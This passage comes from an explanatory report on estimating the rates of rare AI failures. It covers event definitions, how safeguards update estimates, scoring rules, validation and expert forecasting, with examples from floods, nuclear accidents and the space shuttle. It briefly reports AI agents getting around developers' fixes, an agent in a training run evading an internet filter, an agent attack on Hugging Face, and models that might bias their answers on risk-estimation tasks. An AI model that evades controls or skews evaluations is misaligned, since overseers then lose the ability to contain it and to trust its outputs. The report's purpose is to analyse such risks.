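To fix this, Barlow and colleagues build the reason for the study into the likelihood. In *partial conditioning*, they take it as given that the last flood exceeded the threshold, so that flood affects the fit only through the size of the excess. In *full conditioning*, they also take it as given that all the earlier floods stayed below the threshold. These methods gave tail shapes of −0.05 and −0.04 for the Lune. Usually nobody has recorded the threshold, so analysts have to choose it and should report results for several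 values. Barlow and colleagues recommend full conditioning when the threshold is unknown, unless the results are clearly too large or the threshold is probably below the 50-year level.

A jump in the estimate after an extreme event can be correct. The Lune also flooded in 1995, which sharply raised the estimated return levels, and they stayed higher in later years. An analyst who had removed that flood to avoid bias would have kept underestimating the risk.

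The gamma calculation at the start of this section needs no correction for the stopping rule if the analysts chose the hazard and the prior beforehand. The likelihood is the same whether they stopped at an event or on a fixed date. But their estimate can be too high if they chose the hazard because the event happened. Suppose 100 independent kinds of failure each happen once in 1,000 years on average. One of them will occur about every ten years, and a team that studies only that one will think it unusually common. The team can avoid this error by basing its prior on all 100 kinds.

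When estimating a failure rate from a simple count, analysts can avoid bias by choosing the end date in advance and continuing to record exposure until then, even after an event. If they stop at the k-th event, after an exposure of t, the estimate k / t is too high on average. Using (k − 1) / t removes this bias when k is at least two, but with a single event it always gives zero, which is too low.

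### Redefining, double-counting or dropping the event

The size of the update depends largely on what counts as an event. If only the most severe nuclear accidents count, Fukushima doubles the estimated rate, because Chernobyl was the only earlier one. Fukushima adds 11% to the count of core meltdowns, and would add 1.5% to a broader list of 67 accidents. Someone who chooses the definition after the event can therefore make it look more or less alarming.

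People can also redefine failure to keep the record clean. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in the shuttle's engines and began to count only a completely broken blade, which let it say that no engine had failed. Feynman conceded that the cracks might be only a maintenance problem, but NASA had little evidence that they always grew slowly enough for that. A developer could similarly stop counting break-ins by AI agents that believed their target was simulated.

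Narrowing the definition of a failure to match the event's details can make the failure rate look too low. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could define the failure as agents coordinating through a package server to attack a company that hosts datasets. This definition fits that event but excludes Anthropic's incidents, and the rate would look close to zero once the developer blocked that exact path. Analysts should keep the definition they had before the event and report any new one separately.

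Analysts double-count an event when they include it in the data and also use expert opinions that already reflect it. Suppose an expert's original opinion counts as one event in 20 years. After an event in the following year, the estimate should be two events in 21 years, or one every 10.5 years. If the analysts ask the expert again, she may already have raised her opinion to two events in 20 years. Adding the event to that opinion gives three in 21 years, or one every seven years. Analysts can avoid this by using opinions recorded before the event, or by using only the new opinion and leaving the event out of the data.

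The opposite error is to drop the event because its circumstances were unique. The Fukushima accident followed a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami more than ten metres high, but waves of that height had hit the area before. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque point out that researchers had documented them in the 1980s and that the plant's operator and regulator ignored this evidence. Every disaster is unique if described in enough detail, so the decision to keep the event should depend on whether other systems share the weakness it exposed.

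Analysts can guard against several of these errors by fitting the model with and without the event and publishing both results.

| Event | Model | Return period without it | Return period with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuelan rainfall | Two seasons | 130 years | 70 years |
| River Lune flood | Standard fit | 2,561 years | 188 years |
| Fukushima | Constant rate | 1,620 reactor-years | 1,500 reactor-years |
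| Fukushima | Recent years weighted most | 22,600 reactor-years | 510 reactor-years |

The Fukushima rows compare estimates from data up to 2010 and up to 2011, so a small part of the difference comes from the extra year of data. How the event is treated matters mainly when the estimates with and without it support different decisions, as they might for flood defences on the Lune. The decision then depends on one observation, and the people paying for it should know that.

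### When the event changes the system

Developers changed how they worked after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its model training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The record of agent runs from before these changes therefore no longer describes the system that will produce the next failure.

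If agents do no risky work for a month after an extreme event, the absence of incidents that month provides almost no evidence that the system has become safer, because we would expect it at any failure rate. Analysts should measure exposure in comparable agent runs rather than calendar weeks, so that a pause adds nothing to it.

New safeguards do justify a lower estimate, but only as far as there is reason to believe that they work. Suppose a safeguard has probability q of reducing the rate λ to a fraction r of its old value, and otherwise does nothing. The expected rate is:

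λ × [(1 − q) + q × r]

Suppose incidents with separate causes occur twice a year, and an effective safeguard would cut that rate by 90%. The table shows how the expected rate changes with evidence if the developer initially thinks the safeguard is 50% likely to be effective.

| Evidence after the change | Probability that it works | Expected incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.1 |
| One clean year of normal use | 86% | 0.46 |
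| Two clean years of normal use | 97% | 0.25 |
| An incident almost immediately | 9% | 1.8 |

A developer who assumed from the first day that the safeguard worked would expect 0.2 incidents a year, less than a fifth of the figure in the first row. OpenAI's experience supports the more cautious estimate. Its agents got around the early July fixes within a day. On 20 September, after the summer's pauses and new controls, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it showed that agents could still get around the controls.

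Even a successful repair removes only some of the possible causes of failure. NASA redesigned the booster joint that had destroyed Challenger, along with other high-risk parts of the shuttle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. The joint didn't cause another loss, but Columbia broke up because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a retrospective analysis for NASA, Hamlin (2011) finds that the space shuttle's safety improved little over the first 25 flights, with large improvements only after events such as the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The total risk fell almost tenfold over the programme, so giving Challenger full weight in every later estimate would have overstated the later risk. Hamlin also finds that risk could rise when NASA gave up safety margin for performance. An AI developer might do the same by giving agents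 more access after adding a monitor.

Developers can test a repair sooner by recreating the incident with the new safeguards in place. This shows whether the repair prevents the same failure, but not how many other ways the system could fail. Feynman faced the same uncertainty when he estimated the risk from the space shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half, and engineers had apparently solved many of the problems. He still allowed for at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, a probability of one in 500 per engine per mission, because some repairs might not have addressed the true cause.

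## Checking a model that has few outcomes to be checked against

Weather forecasters can check their calibration easily because every day brings a new outcome. This check rarely works for a model of severe AI failures. The model gives low probabilities to almost all the events it covers, and almost none of these events occur, whether or not the probabilities are right.

### How many outcomes a test needs

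Suppose a model gives a 1% chance of a severe failure in each of many independent trials, such as one-year deployments at different firms. By the rule of three, a reviewer needs about 300 trials with no failures to reject the forecast as too high at the usual 5% level. For a forecast of 1 in 10,000, the reviewer needs about 30,000 such trials.

Even with 300 trials, a model that forecasts a 1% chance of failure will probably pass if it is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the true probability is 0.5%, the reviewer can reject the forecast as too high only if there are no failures, and the chance of that is 22%. If the true probability is 2%, the reviewer needs at least seven failures to reject the forecast as too low, and the chance of seeing that many is about 39%.

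An early failure is more informative. Under the 1% forecast, the chance of a failure within the first five trials is 4.9%, so a failure that soon is enough to reject the forecast as too low at the 5% level. But a reviewer who applies this test to 20 accurate forecasts should expect to reject about one of them by chance.

### What scoring rules reward

A *scoring rule* gives each forecast a penalty that depends on what happened, which lets reviewers compare forecasters directly. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they really believe. The two most common proper rules are:

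Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

log penalty = −ln(probability that the forecaster gave to what happened)

The table shows how much the expected penalty exceeds that of a forecaster who states the true probability. The log penalties are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| True probability | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
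|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.00008 | 0.00016 |

The Brier penalty depends only on how many percentage points the forecast is off by, so a tenfold error about a rare failure gets no larger a penalty than a trivial error about a coin toss. The log penalty is at least 40 times as large for the tenfold error as for the trivial one, and about twice as large for underestimating the risk as for overestimating it. This suits a developer who would rather take an unnecessary precaution than miss a failure. However, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite log penalty, so a single forecast can decide a whole comparison.

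Neither rule makes up for a lack of outcomes. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of failure at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. Under the log penalty, the first gains about 0.009 on the second in every clean trial and loses 2.3 when a failure occurs, so one failure cancels the gains from 254 clean trials. Under the Brier penalty, one failure cancels the gains from 181. Until a failure occurs, the forecaster with the lower number is always ahead, even if the true probability is 5%.

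In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposed a penalty designed for tiny probabilities, called the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the penalty is:

q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from t = q to t = p

The number α controls whether underestimates or overestimates get the larger penalty, and the two are about equal when α is about 1.5. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for a one-in-100,000 event as for a one-in-a-billion event. Users who care most about the rarest events can multiply the penalty by a further factor of q^(−γ). With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

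The next table gives the penalty for three kinds of error when ε is a thousandth of the true probability and γ is zero.

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 993 |

With α = 0, the loss is equivalent to squared error, and always estimating zero scores far better than estimating ten times too high. With α = 2, zero is by far the worst of the three estimates. The size of that penalty is partly arbitrary, because making ε ten times smaller would raise it from 993 to almost 10,000.

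The choice of α can also change which estimation method scores better, as it did in a comparison of splitting and activation extrapolation on small models. Developers should therefore choose α before they see the results. More fundamentally, the formula requires the true probability. Researchers can use it to compare methods on models small enough to measure by brute force, but not to score a forecast of how often AI agents will cause a disaster.

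### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually wait until a disaster has happened to ask who predicted it. Suppose disasters strike in ten of 1,000 weeks. One forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance every week, and an alarmist gives 90%. If reviewers score only the ten disaster weeks, the accurate forecaster has an average Brier penalty of 0.98 and the alarmist has 0.01. Over all 1,000 weeks, the accurate forecaster's average is 0.01 and the alarmist's is 0.80.

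*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this problem also affects forecasts that give a full range of outcomes. In its simulation, an informed forecaster receives a useful but imperfect signal before each outcome. An uninformed forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and an extremist has the same signal as the informed forecaster but always predicts a far higher outcome. The researchers scored all three with the *continuous ranked probability score*, where lower is better. This score adds up the Brier penalties for the question "Will the outcome exceed z?" over every possible z.

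| Forecaster | All occasions | Only the highest 5% of outcomes | All occasions, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores best if reviewers keep only the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues explain that discarding the other occasions makes a proper scoring rule improper, because forecasters then do best by forecasting as if a disaster were certain. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. With a precise enough signal, the informed forecaster would have scored better than the extremist even on the extreme cases.

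The last column shows the remedy, a *threshold-weighted score*, which includes every occasion but evaluates forecasts only at high values of z. For AI losses, reviewers could ask each year whether the largest loss will exceed $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, then add the three Brier penalties, including in years when nothing happens. Someone who predicts a billion-dollar loss every year would be penalized for each false alarm.

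Threshold weighting corrects the incentive but adds no information. In the table, the informed forecaster's threshold-weighted score is only about 5% better than the uninformed one's, compared with 19% on the ordinary score. Lerch and colleagues also found that, in tests with only about five expected outcomes in the tail, the ordinary log penalty often identified the correct forecast better than weighted scores did. This was partly because the competing forecasts also differed in the middle of the distribution, where there were plenty of outcomes. The ordinary penalty's advantage would shrink for two models that make the same predictions for ordinary losses and differ only on catastrophes.

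Reviewers can safely group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For example, they could collect every case in which an analyst gave at least a 10% chance of a serious break-in by an AI agent, and count how many break-ins followed. Grouping by outcome misleads even when forecasters don't exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that extreme outcomes, taken alone, will appear larger than predicted even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

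Real forecasters have faced this dilemma. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and an official with failing to warn the public. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015. A scientist who expects to be prosecuted for failing to warn has a strong reason to warn too often.

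### Checks that compare predictions with outcomes

Analysts can still test parts of a model, or test it on events less severe than the ones that matter most. The strongest partial check is to predict the results of a larger sample before looking at it. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and OpenAI similarly fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the observed failure rates. But if a dangerous type of query is rare enough, the larger sample can miss it too.

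The next strongest check is to recover a known rate from synthetic data. Analysts choose a true failure rate, simulate many records from it, and check how often their method's intervals contain that rate. The database firm could use this to test the two priors it considered earlier. With the Jeffreys prior, a million hours without a loss gave a 95% upper bound of 1.92 losses per million hours. If the true rate is 2, 13.5% of simulated records contain no losses, and the bound is too low in each of them, so the method is a little overconfident at that rate.

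The prior based on other vendors does much worse if those vendors are a poor guide. Suppose the firm's true rate is 0.5 losses per million hours, five times the other vendors' average. After a million hours, the 95% upper bound is below the true rate in 99.8% of simulated records. Such a simulation can show how badly a wrong prior would mislead the firm, but not whether the prior is wrong. It also covers only the kinds of scenarios the analysts thought to include.

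A *backtest* tests whether a model would have predicted past events. When the record contains no catastrophes, analysts have to use milder events, which may not distinguish between models of the tail. The insurer's record has 12 losses above $10 million. The model with a tail shape of 0.2 predicts that 2.2 of them will exceed $30 million, and the models with shapes of 0.5 and 0.8 predict 3.0 and 3.6. A count of three would be consistent with all three models, although they give very different 1,000-year losses.

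Jackson and colleagues add that estimates of damage vary so much between sources that backtesting is difficult even when a record exists. They also expect attacks without AI to become harder to identify as criminals build AI into their normal work, leaving analysts without a baseline for measuring how much harm AI adds.

Analysts need fewer severe outcomes to check a single component of the model. For example, a randomised trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and analysts can compare the result with the model's estimate before using the result as an input. Such a trial may detect only large errors. If 20% of 50 novices succeed without AI and 40% of another 50 succeed with it, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. Accurate components can also combine into an inaccurate model, as when the database firm's safeguards share a cause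 of failure.

Pooling many forecasts is another way to get more outcomes. Three hundred independent questions, each with a 1% forecast, can provide as much evidence in one year as one such question would in 300 years. Reviewers add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, who asked biosecurity experts and futurists how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and the upper ends to 5.4.

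If the attacks are independent, an expected total of 2.75 implies a 6% chance of a decade without any. Observing no attacks in a decade would therefore not quite be enough to reject the midpoint estimates at the 5% level, though it would be enough to reject the upper ones.

A pooled total can also hide errors that cancel out. If half of the 300 events are impossible and the other half have a true probability of 2%, the expected total is still three. If the questions all depend on how fast AI improves, one surprise could change most of the answers at once, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent questions.

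### Checks that use only the models

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see how much each one affects the result. If an input barely affects the result, an error in it does little harm. In the database firm's fault tree, doubling the number of attempted deletions doubles the expected permanent losses, while raising the common-cause share from 1% to 10% multiplies them by about five. The firm should therefore put more effort into estimating that share.

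Jackson and colleagues also suggest calculating *Shapley values*, which divide responsibility for a result among the inputs. If the ranking of the inputs stays roughly the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is at least internally consistent, though it could be consistently wrong. Neither method can vary a cause of failure that nobody included in the model.

The weakest check is agreement between models. When two teams reach similar estimates from different assumptions, those estimates deserve more confidence than either would alone, but the teams can share errors, just as experts can. Simulated experts add another problem because the models estimating the risk are often closely related to the models being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that future models might recognise a risk-estimation task and bias their answers.

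Weather forecasters combine models by *Bayesian model averaging*, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Jackson and colleagues recommend learning from this approach. However, with no catastrophes on record, the weights for the tail would come mostly from the analysts' prior beliefs. Examining why the models' estimates differ may then be more useful than averaging them, because it can show which assumption most affects the result.

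### What the 2026 workshop concluded

Jackson and colleagues describe validation as one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Analysts need outcomes to show that a model is accurate, but the model's purpose is to prevent them. The workshop's participants didn't resolve this. They proposed partial validation and measures of internal quality as substitutes, but acknowledged that a model can do well on internal measures and still misrepresent the world.

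The paper argues that the standard of proof should depend on the decision. An incomplete list of scenarios gives a lower bound, which may be good enough for choosing between safeguards but is much less suitable for declaring a system safe, because that requires an upper bound. A developer who has validated a model only for choosing between safeguards has not really validated it for declaring a system safe.

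The participants were more confident about a modest form of checking, in which analysts list a model's assumptions with the evidence for each. For example, a model might assume that attackers need an expert to complete some step. If analysts learn from threat reports or usage logs that amateurs now complete it alone, they know which part to revise. Jackson and colleagues say that analysts should revise a model when such changes occur, not only on a schedule. A much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack would be a reason to revisit the estimate.

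Checking the model depends on who can see the evidence. Developers hold the usage logs, and they have a commercial interest in low estimates. The paper therefore recommends independent reviewers and says an organisation shouldn't audit a model it was paid to help build.

### How well people judge low probabilities

Many of a model's inputs come from experts, so the model also depends on how well they judge small probabilities. Experts on AI catastrophes have neither background data nor feedback on their earlier judgements, and Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that poor probability judgements are common where either is missing.

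The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest study of such judgements, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' figure was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%.

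*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side persuaded the other much during four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

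The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that never predicts a disaster will always look good over a period without one. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

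AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. This is evidence that superforecasters' lower numbers aren't always more accurate. But all four results reflected the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one independent piece of evidence than four.

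The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so short-term accuracy gives reviewers little help in choosing which estimates to trust. The institute will have more answers in 2030, but long-range forecasts can take decades to check. *Long range subjective probability* examines experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could fully score until 2022.

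In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very concerned or very sceptical about AI. The concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they still disagreed. They also estimated how various events before 2030 would change their forecasts. Rodriguez and Harris report that learning the answer to the most informative question would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average.

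The average change in an estimate can be small even when a surprising event would change it a lot. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this finding only a 1% chance, so it hardly affected the average. Asking for such commitments in advance is useful even when it doesn't produce agreement, because reviewers can check them later.

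The wording of a question can matter more than the respondent's expertise. According to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages, a change equivalent to going from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20 million. The commenter suspects that a percentage scale draws people towards numbers between 1 and 99, and asks whether experts have the same problem. Analysts can test this by asking half of their experts for odds and the other half for percentages.

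The estimate also depends on how analysts combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts give probabilities of one in 10, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. The mean is about 2%, almost entirely because of the highest answer, while the median is 0.01%. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke found that errors in expert forecasts appear to have very fat tails. If they do, the average may never settle on a stable value as more experts are added. The median is more stable, but it ignores how high the highest answer is, and the expert who gave that answer may know something the others don't.

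### What to report with an estimate

Readers can judge an estimate more easily if analysts also report the event definition, the exposure, an interval, how much of the result comes from the prior, which scenarios they left out, and what observation would force them to revise the estimate.

Suppose the database firm's agents have worked for five million hours and caused one unrecoverable loss. The firm uses the prior from other vendors, which counts as two losses in 20 million hours. Its report might look like this:

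| Item | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent destroys live customer data that no backup can restore. Losses with the same cause count once. |
| Exposure | 5 million agent-hours with the current version, with every log searched |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 0.12 losses per million hours (0.025 to 0.29) |
| Share due to the prior | 80%. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate would be 0.30 (0.02 to 0.93). |
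| Omitted scenarios | Criminals taking control of an agent, and an agent corrupting data so slowly that the backups are corrupt too. Both would raise the rate. |
| Forces a revision | Three or more losses in the next 5 million hours, or a new version of the agent |

The 80% comes from rewriting the posterior mean as a weighted average:

posterior mean = [b / (b + t)] × prior mean + [t / (b + t)] × observed rate

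With b at 20 million hours and t at 5 million, the prior gets a weight of 20/25, or 0.8. The prior mean is 0.1 and the observed rate is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. A customer who reads this entry knows to ask how similar the other vendors' agents are, because most of the estimate depends on the answer. An estimate of severity needs the same six items, with results for every tail shape that fits the data.

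The firm set the limit at three losses because its model gives only a 3.5% chance of that many in the next five million hours. If three losses occur, adding them to the record would raise the estimate to 0.20 losses per million hours. If the firm instead concludes that the other vendors' agents were never comparable and replaces their record with the Jeffreys prior, the estimate would rise to 0.45. The firm should say in advance which it will do, because after three losses it will have a reason to prefer the lower number.
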